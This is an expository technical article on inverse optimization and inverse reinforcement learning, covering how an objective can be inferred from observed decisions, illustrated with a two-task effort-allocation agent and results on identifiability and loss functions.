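# Inverse optimization and inferring the objectives of AI systems from their behaviour

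## Inferring an objective from decisions: the background

Inverse optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that starts from decisions somebody has already made and computes an objective under which those decisions would be the best available, or close to it. Ordinary optimization works in the other direction, computing the best decision from an objective and some constraints. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes researchers using inverse optimization to estimate drivers' route preferences, consumers' utility from their electricity use and the clinical aims behind medical treatments.

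Inverse optimization is a type of inverse problem, in which scientists know the effects of a process and want to infer the causes. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) gives an example from geophysics. Nobody can measure the radius of the Earth's metallic core directly, but geophysicists can infer it from quantities they can measure. In inverse optimization, the process is a decision, and the observer assumes that the decision-maker was optimizing something.

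Two problems in AI research have this form. Researchers in value learning want an AI system to observe what people do and infer what they want. Others want to infer a trained AI system's goals from its behaviour, because its developers chose a training process but generally did not write down its goals. The mathematics is the same whether the decisions come from people or from an AI system.

### The forward problem and its inverse

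The *agent* makes decisions. The *observer* sees them and tries to infer the agent's *objective*, the function that the observer models the agent as optimizing. An objective in this sense is part of a model of behaviour and need not correspond to anything stored inside the agent.

The *forward problem* is the optimization problem that the observer assumes the agent solves:

minimize f(x, θ) over all x in X.

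Here x is the decision, X is the set of decisions that the constraints allow, and θ is the set of parameters that the observer does not know. In the most general version, θ can also affect the constraints, but most papers assume the constraints are known and infer only the parameters of the objective. In the linear case, θ is a list of weights, one for each component of the decision, and f is the weighted sum of the components.

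An agent may face the forward problem many times under different limits or inputs. Each instance in which the observer sees a decision is a *situation*. For example, a commuter's preferences might stay the same for years while roadworks change the available routes from week to week.

Suppose the observer sees the decision x̂. The inverse problem is to find a θ under which x̂ is optimal. The set of all such θ is the *inverse-feasible set*:

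all θ such that f(x̂, θ) ≤ f(x, θ) for every x in X.

When there are several situations, an objective must pass this test in each of them. Adding a situation therefore either shrinks the set of objectives that pass or leaves it unchanged.

Operations researchers usually write about a *cost*, which an agent minimizes, while reinforcement learning researchers usually write about a *reward* (also called a *utility*), which an agent maximizes. A reward is the negative of a cost, so the inequality above is reversed for rewards.

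For a concrete case, take an AI agent that divides its effort between two tasks. It puts x1 units of effort into the first and x2 into the second, neither of which can be negative, and it maximizes the reward

p·x1 + (1−p)·x2,

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the first task matters. In situation A the agent can spend at most 3 units on either task and at most 4 in total, so x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 3 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4. It chooses (3, 1). The observer knows the limits, sees the choice, and wants p.

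### Linear programs, prices and Markov decision processes

The agent in this example solves a *linear program*, meaning that its objective is a weighted sum of the decision variables and each constraint is a linear inequality. The allowed decisions form a region with flat sides (in two dimensions, a polygon). If that region is bounded, at least one of its corners is optimal.

Linear programs are the simplest *convex problems*. In a convex problem, every point on the line between two allowed decisions is also an allowed decision, and between any two points on its graph, the cost function never rises above the line joining them. Therefore, a decision that no small allowed change can improve is at least as good as every other allowed decision.

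Each constraint in such a problem has a *dual variable*, or shadow price, which measures the rate at which the best attainable result improves as the constraint is loosened. Suppose a delivery firm has 80 van-hours a day and plans its routes to minimize cost. If one more van-hour would save it 20 euros, the shadow price of the van-hour limit is 20 euros per van-hour. If vans are already standing idle, the shadow price is zero, because an extra van-hour would save nothing.

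With prices, the observer can avoid comparing the observed decision with every alternative, as the definition of the inverse-feasible set requires. There may be a huge number of alternatives, or infinitely many. In a linear program, a decision is optimal exactly when there are non-negative prices that fully account for the objective and are zero on every constraint with room to spare, so the observer can use a short list of equations instead. Convex problems have a similar test under mild conditions. Problems whose decisions must be whole numbers have no test this compact. Chan and colleagues explain that the inverse methods for them either need exponentially many variables and constraints or generate alternative decisions a few at a time.

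Many agents make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what they face next. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value v(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent can expect from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

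v(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ·(the expected value of the next state).

With finitely many states and actions, one can rewrite the whole problem as a linear program.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the inverse problem for this model. The observer knows the states, the actions and how actions change the state, and sees either the agent's policy or a sample of its behaviour. The observer then looks for a reward function that the policy maximizes. In the terms above, the policy is the decision, the Markov decision process is the forward problem, and the reward function is the objective.

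### Three conditions for a well-posed problem

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions that a mathematical problem should meet. As stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Well-posed problem*, they are that a solution exists for any data, that it is unique, and that it is stable. Stability means that for any tolerance ε there is a δ such that data sets closer together than δ give solutions closer together than ε. A problem is *well-posed* if it meets all three conditions and *ill-posed* if it fails any of them. The problem of inferring an objective from decisions may fail any of the three.

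Existence fails when no candidate objective makes the observed behaviour optimal. If the agent in situation A had chosen (2, 1), it would have left unspent a unit of effort that it could have put into either task. At least one task has a positive weight whatever p is, so no p makes (2, 1) optimal. Real decisions often fit no candidate objective either, because people and machines make mistakes, instruments record decisions inaccurately, or the observer's list of constraints omits one the agent had to respect.

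Some objective always fits the observed decisions if we allow the one that is zero everywhere, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one decision to another. But the zero objective fits all behaviour equally well, so it explains none of it. Allowing it also means that no other objective can be the only one that fits. Scale creates a second problem for uniqueness, because an agent that minimizes a cost function also minimizes twice that function. The effort example avoids both problems because its two weights must add up to one. Even with zero excluded and the scale fixed, there may be more than one answer, because two substantially different objectives may lead to the same decision in every situation the observer has seen.

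More data of the same kind may not help with this. An objective is *identifiable* if the behaviour would determine it given unlimited data and a correct model of the agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward in IRL is not identifiable even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result that indicates how much remains undetermined under a common model of agents that choose partly at random, over a fixed number of time steps. For any choice of one number for each state at each step, exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal and gives the states those numbers as their values. An observer who knows the policy exactly is therefore still missing one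 number per state per step.

One response is to gather more varied evidence. For agents of this partly random kind, Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, recover that reward up to a constant. The other response is to infer a set of rewards instead of a single one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work that makes IRL well-posed by asking for all the rewards compatible with the policy. This set is unique and always contains at least the zero reward, but anyone who needs a single objective to act on still has to choose one from it.

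Stability is the condition that gets the least attention, but estimates in linear problems can be very unstable. Consider an observer who sees many noisy decisions in one situation and looks for the linear objective whose optimal decisions lie nearest to them. Chan and colleagues explain that some best-fitting objective is then perpendicular to one of the flat sides of the allowed region, so the estimate can take only as many directions as the region has sides. A slight shift in the data can make a different side fit best. If the two sides are perpendicular, that shift turns the estimate by 90 degrees, which gives a very different account of what the agent wants.

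### From shortest paths to noisy data

Inverse optimization took shape in the early 1990s with a problem about roads. In *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, Burton and Toint (1992) consider traffic planners who have estimated what each stretch of road costs a driver in time, distance or money. Drivers often judge these costs differently, and the planners can observe some of the routes drivers take. The task is to change the estimated costs as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, so that the observed routes become the cheapest ones. In a small example with eight junctions and 13 one-way links, an observed route costs 31 under the initial estimates, while the cheapest route between the same two junctions costs 13, so the new costs have to close a gap of 18. Burton and Toint also had a use in seismology in mind. Seismic waves follow the quickest path,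 so the times when an earthquake's waves reach recording stations carry information about the rock in between.

The planners' initial estimate is an example of a *nominal objective*, a guess made before seeing the decisions. The observer looks for an answer close to this guess. Ahuja and Orlin also used a nominal objective, and extended the method from road networks to linear programs in general. Given a nominal cost vector c and an allowed decision, they look for the cost vector d closest to c that makes the decision optimal. They measure distance by either the weighted sum of the changes or the largest weighted change, and prove that under both measures the inverse of a linear program is itself a linear program. They also prove that, under reasonable regularity conditions, if a forward problem with linear costs can be solved efficiently, so can its inverse.

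IRL developed separately. After Russell's 1998 paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. It gave two algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and a third for one who has only a sample of trajectories. The main difficulty was what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, the large number of rewards that fit. They preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which again led to a linear program. Despite the resemblance, Chan and colleagues describe "limited cross-pollination" between the two fields.

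Much of this early work assumed that some objective fits the decisions perfectly. That is reasonable when the aim is to design incentives. For example, a planner who sets road tolls wants drivers' self-interested choices to produce the most efficient flow of traffic, and tolls that make this flow only roughly optimal for the drivers may fail to produce it. The assumption is much less reasonable when the aim is to estimate what an agent wants from records of what it did. During the 2010s, researchers increasingly studied this second task, and decisions that are noisy, inconsistent or only nearly optimal.

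Chan and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the journal *Operations Research* in 2025, divide the field along this line. *Classical* inverse optimization demands a perfect fit. Among the objectives in the inverse-feasible set of every observed decision, it picks the one with the smallest value of some function h(θ), which is typically the distance from a nominal objective. *Data-driven* inverse optimization drops the demand and penalizes misfit instead:

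minimize κ·h(θ) + the average, over the observed decisions, of loss(θ).

The *loss* measures how far a decision is from being optimal under θ. One version, the *suboptimality loss*, is how much worse the decision scores than the best one available. Another, the *distance loss*, is how far the decision lies from the nearest optimal one. The term h(θ) now acts as a *regularizer*, which favours some objectives over others regardless of the data, and the number κ sets how strongly.

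If the agent chooses (3, 1) on one day and (2, 1) on another under the same limits, a classical method finds no p that fits both choices. A data-driven method still returns a value of p, so the observer has to check the size of the remaining loss to judge whether the agent was maximizing an objective of that form.

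## Finding every objective that makes a decision optimal

In a linear program, shadow prices give the observer a short test of whether a decision is optimal. In *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, Ahuja and Orlin (1998) used this test to describe the whole inverse-feasible set.

### From prices to objectives

Suppose the agent maximizes a reward r·x, where r lists the weights on the components of the decision x, and r·x is the weighted sum. It faces m constraints of the form

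a_i·x ≤ b_i.

We can think of b_i as the available amount of resource i, where a_i lists how much of that resource one unit of each component of the decision uses. Ahuja and Orlin minimize a cost and write the constraints as lower bounds, which only reverses the signs. The observer knows the constraints and sees the decision x̂, which satisfies them.

Now give each constraint a price λ_i that is zero or positive, and suppose that these prices account for the reward:

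r = λ_1·a_1 + λ_2·a_2 + … + λ_m·a_m.

In words, the reward from one more unit of any component equals the total price of the resources that the unit uses. No allowed decision uses more than b_i of resource i, so no allowed decision can earn more than λ_1·b_1 + … + λ_m·b_m, the price of everything available. The observed decision falls short of this ceiling by

λ_1·(b_1 − a_1·x̂) + … + λ_m·(b_m − a_m·x̂).

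Each term is a price multiplied by the unused amount of a resource, so no term is negative. The shortfall is therefore zero exactly when every resource that is not fully used has a price of zero. This condition is called *complementary slackness*. When it holds, x̂ reaches the ceiling, so no alternative can do better.

Conversely, if x̂ is optimal, such prices exist. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove this in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* using Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. A constraint is *active* if x̂ leaves it no room to spare. If no combination of non-negative prices on the active constraints adds up to r, the lemma gives a direction in which the reward rises and the agent uses no more of any exhausted resource. A small enough step in that direction also satisfies the other constraints, because they have room to spare, so x̂ was not optimal.

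*Strong duality* is the condition that the reward equals the ceiling:

r·x̂ = λ_1·b_1 + … + λ_m·b_m.

This is the same as a shortfall of zero, since a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Strong duality and complementary slackness therefore give the same set of objectives. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice between them matters once decisions are imperfect, because the two conditions suggest different measures of error.

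The prices of inactive constraints are zero, so those constraints drop out. What remains is Ahuja and Orlin's characterization. The inverse-feasible set consists of all r that one can write as

r = the sum, over the active constraints, of λ_i·a_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0.

An observer who is mistaken about the exact size of a limit that the agent never came near will still get the right set.

Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, use a version for agents that choose how much of each activity to carry out to meet fixed requirements at minimum cost. If the agent uses an activity, its cost must equal the value, at the shadow prices, of what it contributes to the requirements, which gives the observer an equation. If the agent leaves an activity at zero, its cost must be at least the value of what it would contribute, which gives the observer only a lower bound on that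 cost.

### The cone of objectives

Each a_i points out of the allowed region, at a right angle to the flat side on which constraint i is active, and is called the *normal* of that side. The objectives that fit are the non-negative combinations of the active normals. They form a *cone*, which means that adding any two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another objective that fits.

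The width of the cone depends on where the decision lies. In two dimensions, two sides meet at a corner (a *vertex*), and every direction between their normals makes that corner optimal. A decision partway along an edge has only one active normal, so only that direction makes it optimal. In the interior no constraint is active, so only the zero objective works. Chan, Lee and Terekhov stress in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* that if the zero objective is excluded, the exact inverse problem has no solution for an interior decision, even one very close to the boundary.

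When a decision has n components, the cone of objectives that make a vertex optimal is n-dimensional. The observer can narrow the objective to a single direction only if the decision lies inside a flat side of dimension n − 1.

Unfortunately for the observer, agents with linear objectives nearly always choose vertices. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the allowed region is bounded and the weights come from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a unique vertex with probability one. Watching the agent repeat the same choice does not narrow the cone, because the cone depends only on the decision and the constraints.

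In their simulations, more records of the same decision improved the estimate of that decision but not the estimate of the objective. They generated random linear problems with 10, 20 or 50 variables, and up to 10,000 noisy records of one optimal decision in each. With 10 variables, the median error in the estimated decision fell from 1.5 to 0.06 as the number of records rose from 10 to 10,000. The recovered objectives made the true decision optimal in at least 95% of cases. But the median cosine between the recovered and true objectives was only 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and it did not improve with more records.

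### The two-task agent

In situation A, the agent from the previous section can spend at most 3 units of effort on each task and 4 in total. It chooses (3, 1). Two constraints are active: x1 ≤ 3, with normal (1, 0), and x1 + x2 ≤ 4, with normal (1, 1). The agent's weights are (p, 1−p), so the prices must satisfy

(p, 1−p) = λ_1·(1, 0) + λ_2·(1, 1).

The second component gives λ_2 = 1−p, and the first then gives λ_1 = 2p−1. Both multipliers must be nonnegative, so p lies between 0.5 and 1. Strong duality also requires the limits, weighted by their multipliers, to sum to the agent's reward. They do, since 3·(2p−1) + 4·(1−p) and 3p + (1−p) both equal 2p+1.

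Other choices in situation A would have given the observer different information:

| Choice | Active constraints | Values of p that fit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | x1 ≤ 3 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| (1, 3) | x2 ≤ 3 and x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≥ 0 | exactly 1 |
| (0, 3) | x2 ≤ 3 and x1 ≥ 0 | exactly 0 |
| (0, 0) | x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 | none |
| (2, 2) | x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | exactly 0.5 |
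| (2, 1) | none | none |

The choice (2, 2) may be less informative than it seems. Only an agent that values the tasks exactly equally could choose it, and even that agent would have many equally good options. A missing constraint or a nonlinear reward may explain the choice better.

Now put the same agent in situation B, where a unit of the first task uses twice as much of the shared budget: 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 6, with x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 3 as before. It chooses (1.5, 3). The active normals are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so

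(p, 1−p) = λ_1·(2, 1) + λ_2·(0, 1).

This gives λ_1 = p/2 and λ_2 = 1 − 1.5p, and λ_2 is non-negative only if p ≤ 2/3. An objective has to fit both situations, so p lies between 0.5 and 2/3.

Exchange rates explain the result. In situation A, the agent could trade one unit of the first task for one of the second, and it put as much as it could into the first, so the first task is worth at least as much per unit as the second. In situation B, giving up a unit of the first task bought two units of the second, and the agent put as much as it could into the second, so the first task is worth at most twice as much per unit. A situation with an exchange rate between one and two would narrow the range further. For example, at a rate of 1.5, the agent's choice would show whether p is above or below 0.6.

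Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the observer wants to know. If the exchange rate were three to one, the agent would favour the second task for every p between 0.5 and 2/3. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) similarly points out that when an inferred objective is used in a new setting, many compatible objectives may still give the same answer about how far a decision there is from optimal. When exact calculation over the whole set is too difficult, it recommends computing the answer under several compatible objectives and reporting the range.

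### Curved objectives and the KKT conditions

The same approach works for convex problems. Suppose the agent minimizes a convex cost f(x, θ) subject to constraints g_i(x) ≤ 0, where each g_i is convex. The *gradient* ∇ of a function lists how fast it changes with each component of x. The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* require prices λ_i ≥ 0 such that

∇f(x̂, θ) + the sum over i of λ_i·∇g_i(x̂) = 0, and λ_i·g_i(x̂) = 0 for every i.

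The first condition means that any small change that lowers the cost violates an active constraint. The second is complementary slackness again. An allowed decision that meets both conditions is optimal. Every optimal decision also meets them, provided that some decision strictly satisfies all the constraints.

In the forward problem x is unknown, and these equations can be highly nonlinear. The observer already knows x̂, so the gradients of the constraints at x̂ are known numbers, and only θ and the Lagrange multipliers are unknown. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), take the objective to be a weighted sum of known functions, with θ as the weights. Both conditions are then linear in the unknowns, even if the known functions are highly nonlinear in x.

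Chan and colleagues credit the general result to Iyengar and Kang, who showed in 2005 that the inverse problem is convex if the constraints are known and the gradient of the objective is linear in θ, possibly plus a constant. If some parameters in the constraints are also unknown, those parameters multiply the unknown dual variables, so the problem is generally no longer convex.

Curvature can make a decision much more informative. Suppose the two-task agent has diminishing returns and maximizes

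p·ln(x1) + (1−p)·ln(x2).

If it chooses (2.5, 1.5) in situation A, only the total limit is active, so one more unit of effort must be worth the same in either task: p/2.5 = (1−p)/1.5. This gives p = 0.625 exactly. Each p between 0.25 and 0.75 has its own best choice on the edge, so the observer can recover p from the choice.

Ahmadi and colleagues consider a decision inside a smooth or flat side, where there is a single normal and its Lagrange multiplier is positive. They show that the weights are then unique up to scale if and only if the gradients of the known functions at that decision are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The gradients cannot be independent if there are more weights than components of the decision, so one such decision cannot determine a long list of values.

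The example also shows that what the observer can infer depends heavily on the assumed form of the objective. Under the logarithmic reward, choosing (3, 1) in situation A is optimal only if p ≥ 0.75, and choosing (1.5, 3) in situation B is optimal only if p ≤ 0.5. No p satisfies both conditions, so the observer can reject the logarithmic form for this agent, although either choice alone would have been compatible with it.

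### When decisions must be whole numbers

Many decisions are discrete, such as whether to assign a worker to a shift. The inverse-feasible set is still a cone when the objective is linear, because each alternative x rules out the objectives under which x beats x̂. But there is no short test based on prices, so the observer has to compare x̂ with the alternatives directly. Bodur, Chan and Zhu explain in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2022) that even checking whether x̂ is optimal under one known objective means solving the forward problem, which is NP-hard in general. Bulut and Ralphs prove in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2015) that one yes-or-no version of the inverse problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, a single better alternative is enough to refute an objective, but confirming one requires showing that no alternative is better.

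Ignoring the whole-number requirement can rule out objectives that explain the decision. Suppose an agent can complete only whole tasks and has time for one and a half. It completes one, the most it can. An observer who treats tasks as divisible sees a decision in the interior of the range from zero to one and a half, and concludes that only the zero objective can explain it. Bodur and colleagues show that this kind of approximation can be arbitrarily bad.

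The standard alternative is a *cutting-plane* method, which Wang introduced for these problems in 2009. The observer begins with a candidate objective and solves the forward problem under it. If some alternative scores higher than x̂, the observer requires x̂ to score at least as well as that alternative, finds a new candidate objective that meets all the requirements so far, and repeats. The method stops when no alternative scores higher than x̂. Suppose the two-task agent must use whole units in situation A, and the observer starts from p = 0.2. Then (1, 3) scores 2.6 and the observed (3, 1) scores 1.4. Requiring (3, 1) to score at least as well gives p ≥ 0.5. The observer next tries p = 0.5, the allowed value closest to the initial guess. No alternative scores higher than (3, 1) there, so the search ends.

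Real problems can take many rounds, each of which requires solving a hard problem. Bodur and colleagues speed up the search by looking for alternatives close to x̂, since any point on the line from x̂ through an alternative rules out the same objectives. They tested several versions on cases built from 73 benchmark problems, and Elhedhli and Okur report 83 cases that no version solved. Elhedhli and Okur's method is faster because it accepts objectives under which x̂ is only nearly optimal. Between them, its two variants found objectives that put x̂ within 1% of optimal in 95% of 177 cases, but within 0.001% in only 68%.

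*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutting-plane method to infer both an expert's costs and the rules of thumb the expert tends to follow. The model rewards following each rule, so the expert can still break one when the benefit is large enough. Models with both rules and costs made better predictions than models with costs alone in shift assignment, production planning and real delivery routing.

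### What choices of this kind cannot determine

Some ambiguities remain however many situations the observer sees. Scale is one of them, and it is a special case of a wider ambiguity: any strictly increasing function of a fitting objective also fits, because it ranks the decisions in the same order. An agent that maximizes R and an agent that maximizes R³ make identical choices. (Keshavarz and colleagues consider only increasing functions that are also convex, so that the new cost stays convex.)

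An observer who considers only weighted sums will not notice this wider ambiguity, because the cube of a weighted sum is not itself a weighted sum. In the two-task example, the claim that the first task is worth between one and two times as much as the second depends on the assumption that reward is proportional to effort. The difference between R and R³ matters if someone uses the inferred objective to make risky choices. Given a choice between a certain R of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 3, an agent that maximizes average R refuses the gamble, which averages only 1.5. An agent that maximizes average R³ accepts it, because the gamble averages 13.5 and the certain option gives 8. In sequential problems, potential shaping also changes the reward without changing the optimal policies.

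The zero objective, like any constant objective, also makes every feasible decision optimal. Researchers add a *normalization* to exclude the zero objective and fix the scale, and each type of normalization adds an assumption about the agent.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, as in the two-task example, assumes that the agent dislikes neither task. For the choices (3, 1) and (1.5, 3), this excludes only the zero objective and rescaled copies of the same objective, because all the combinations of their active normals are already non-negative. But if the agent had chosen (3, 0) in situation A, the normalization would have left only p = 1, and the observer would have concluded that the agent places no value on the second task. Without the sign restriction, every objective with a positive weight on the first task and a negative weight on the second would also fit. Ahmadi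 and colleagues show in general that this normalization can leave a single objective even when a full-dimensional cone of objectives fits the decision.

Requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to one avoids the assumption about signs, but makes the inverse problem harder to solve. Chan, Lee and Terekhov's inverse problem is a linear program when the weights must be non-negative, but it is not convex when they can take either sign.

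Keshavarz and colleagues instead fix the weight on one part of the objective that the observer already knows. In their consumer example, a shopper maximizes utility minus the money spent. Money has a weight of one, so the observer measures utility in money. This works if the shopper cares about money, but would mislead the observer if someone else were paying.

All of these normalizations assume that the agent wants something. If an agent cared about neither task and picked one of the five corners in situation A at random, the observer would still infer a value of p four times out of five. Also observing the agent in situation B, which has four corners, makes this mistake less likely, because only 7 of the 20 possible pairs of corners fit a common p.

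## Loss functions for noisy and suboptimal decisions

When no objective makes every observed decision exactly optimal, data-driven methods pick the objective with the smallest loss. Different loss functions can lead to different objectives from the same data, and some lead to a wrong one however much data the observer collects.

In situation A, the two-task agent can spend at most 3 units of effort on each task and 4 in total. Suppose the observer has 100 records of its choices. In 90 of them the agent chose (3, 1), which fits any weight p from 0.5 to 1 on the first task. In the other ten it chose (2, 1), which fits no value of p.

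### Three sources of misfit

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, list three reasons why decisions may not fit. The first is *measurement noise*. The agent may have chosen (3, 1) every time, and ten of the records may be wrong. The second is *bounded rationality*. The agent may really have chosen (2, 1) ten times because it was careless or could not work out the best option. The third is a wrong *model class*, meaning that no candidate objective describes the agent. For example, the agent may want to avoid effort on some days, which no value of p can express.

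Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) explain in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* that the observer's aim depends on why the model doesn't fit the agent's decisions. If the cause is measurement noise, the observer wants to filter it out and predict (3, 1) every time. If the agent is boundedly rational, the observer wants to predict what it will actually do, including the occasional (2, 1). If the model class is wrong, there is no true p to recover, and the observer can only look for the p that predicts best.

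The records often do not show which reason applies, so an observer can easily mistake bounded rationality for noise, or the reverse. Infeasible records are an exception. The agent cannot spend 5 units when it has 4, so a record of (4, 1) means that either the record or the observer's list of constraints is wrong.

It also matters where the error enters. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) distinguishes errors in the decision from errors in the objective. With an error in the decision, the agent finds the best option and the observer sees a displaced version of it. With an error in the objective, something disturbs the agent's weights before it chooses, and it then picks the best option under the disturbed weights. An error in the objective cannot explain (2, 1), because no weights except zero make that choice optimal. (The Boltzmann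 model, common in IRL, instead assumes that the agent chooses at random but picks better options more often.)

### Four losses

The *KKT loss*, which Keshavarz and colleagues used, measures how badly a decision violates the KKT conditions. The observer chooses non-negative multipliers for the constraints to minimize two errors. The first is the part of the objective's gradient that the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, don't cancel. The second is each constraint's multiplier times its slack, the unused amount.

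Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis introduced the *first-order loss*:

the largest value, over y in X, of ∇f(x̂, θ)·(x̂ − y).

This is how much the agent could reduce its cost by moving from x̂ to another allowed decision if the cost kept changing at the same rate as at x̂.

The *suboptimality loss* uses the actual saving:

f(x̂, θ) − the smallest value of f(y, θ) over y in X.

The *distance loss* ignores costs and compares decisions:

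the smallest value of ‖x̂ − y‖², over all y that are optimal under θ.

A one-dimensional problem from Aswani and colleagues' paper shows how much these losses can differ. An agent picks a number x between 0 and 10, aiming to minimize x² − (θ + u)·x, where u is an input that the observer knows. If θ = 10 and u = 0, the best choice is 5. Suppose the observer records 4. The distance loss is 1. The suboptimality loss is also 1, because the objective is −24 at 4 and −25 at 5. The first-order loss is 12, because the slope of the objective at 4 is −2, and if it stayed at −2, moving from 4 to 10 would lower the objective by 12.

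Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that for any allowed decision and any convex, differentiable cost,

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2)·distance loss.

Here γ measures how strongly the cost curves. A decision at distance d from the optimum costs at least (γ/2)·d² more than the optimum. In the example γ is 2, so the inequalities become 12 ≥ 1 ≥ 1. A linear cost has a constant slope, so its first-order and suboptimality losses are equal. It also has no curvature, so γ is zero and the second inequality doesn't bound the distance. For example, an agent that is nearly indifferent between two distant corners loses very little by going to the wrong one.

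The KKT, first-order and suboptimality losses all lead to convex fitting problems if the candidate objectives are linear in θ and the observer knows the constraints, but the distance loss does not. In a linear program, a small change in θ usually leaves the predicted corner unchanged, but sometimes the prediction jumps to another corner. The distance loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps, so its slope doesn't indicate which way to change θ. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing it is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex. Their exact method tries every point on a grid of parameter values, which is practical for up to about five parameters.

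The suboptimality loss is measured in units of the objective, so the observer can shrink the loss by scaling down the objective. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, note that the problem degenerates if the zero objective is among the candidates. The observer therefore needs a normalization here too, and the choice of normalization can change the answer.

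### Which losses find the right answer

An estimator is *statistically consistent* if it converges to the right answer as the number of observations grows. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the average distance loss is consistent if three identifiability conditions hold, along with some technical ones:

1. Each record is an optimal decision under the true θ plus noise. The noise averages to zero, has finite variance and does not depend on the situation or the decision.
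2. Every other θ leads to different optimal decisions in situations that have a positive probability of occurring.
3. For each θ, situations with more than one optimal decision have probability zero.

The proof uses the fact that, under these conditions, the average squared distance between records and predictions equals the variance of the noise plus the average squared distance between the agent's true decisions and the predictions. The noise variance is the same for every θ, and the second term is zero only for the true θ, so the true θ minimizes the sum.

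Constraints can make the second condition fail. Suppose an agent wants x to be as close as possible to θ, which lies between 0 and 2, but x cannot exceed 1. If it chooses 1, θ could be anything from 1 to 2, and repeating the observation does not narrow the range. Now suppose its target is θ + u, where u varies and the observer knows its value. When u is −1, the agent chooses θ − 1, which reveals θ exactly.

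The KKT and first-order estimators can converge to wrong values even when all three conditions hold. Aswani and colleagues show this with the one-dimensional problem above. The true θ is 10, u is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and the noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1. As the sample size grows, the first-order estimate tends to 9.84 and the KKT estimate to 6.59.

The problem arises when u is 20. The agent would choose 15, but the limit stops it at 10, and the recorded choice is 9 or 11. Under the first-order loss, a record of 9 counts as a failure to take the last available unit, and the loss from that failure is smaller when θ is lower. A record of 11 lies beyond the limit and adds no loss for any θ above 2. The two errors cancel in the data, but only the records of 9 affect the estimate. The distance loss avoids the problem because every candidate θ predicts 10 when u is 20.

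Aswani and colleagues also simulated a linear and a quadratic forward problem, each with one unknown parameter, θ. In the linear problem, the agent minimizes (θ + u)·x with x between −1 and 1, and the true θ is 1. The quadratic problem is like the one above, but with x between 0 and 1 and a true θ of 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in both problems. The table gives the average error in θ over 100 repetitions.

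| Forward problem | Loss | Error with 10 observations | Error with 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Distance | 0.262 | 0.001 |
| Linear | First-order | 0.555 | 0.478 |
| Linear | KKT | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| Quadratic | Distance | 0.458 | 0.006 |
| Quadratic | First-order | 0.949 | 0.296 |
| Quadratic | KKT | 0.507 | 0.024 |

The gap is much larger for the linear problem. Aswani and colleagues explain that the KKT and first-order losses go wrong mainly when the optimal decision is on the boundary of the allowed region, which is almost always the case in a linear program.

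The distance loss also did better when the model class was slightly wrong. In one test, the agent's cost had a stronger quadratic term than any candidate cost in the class. With 1,000 observations, the average squared prediction error, excluding the unavoidable error from noise, was 0.0017 for the distance loss, 0.0042 for the first-order loss and 0.0132 for the KKT loss.

One test used real data from a thermostat in a building at Berkeley. In the model, the occupants trade comfort against energy use. One parameter sets the trade-off, and another sets how their preferred temperature depends on the weather. When fitted to 1,000 settings with the distance loss, the model predicted 14,500 others with a mean squared error of 1.31, compared with 2.21 for the first-order loss and 2.22 for the KKT loss. The typical error was about 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit with the distance loss and 1.5 with the other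 two. Nobody knows the occupants' true objective, so this test can only compare predictions.

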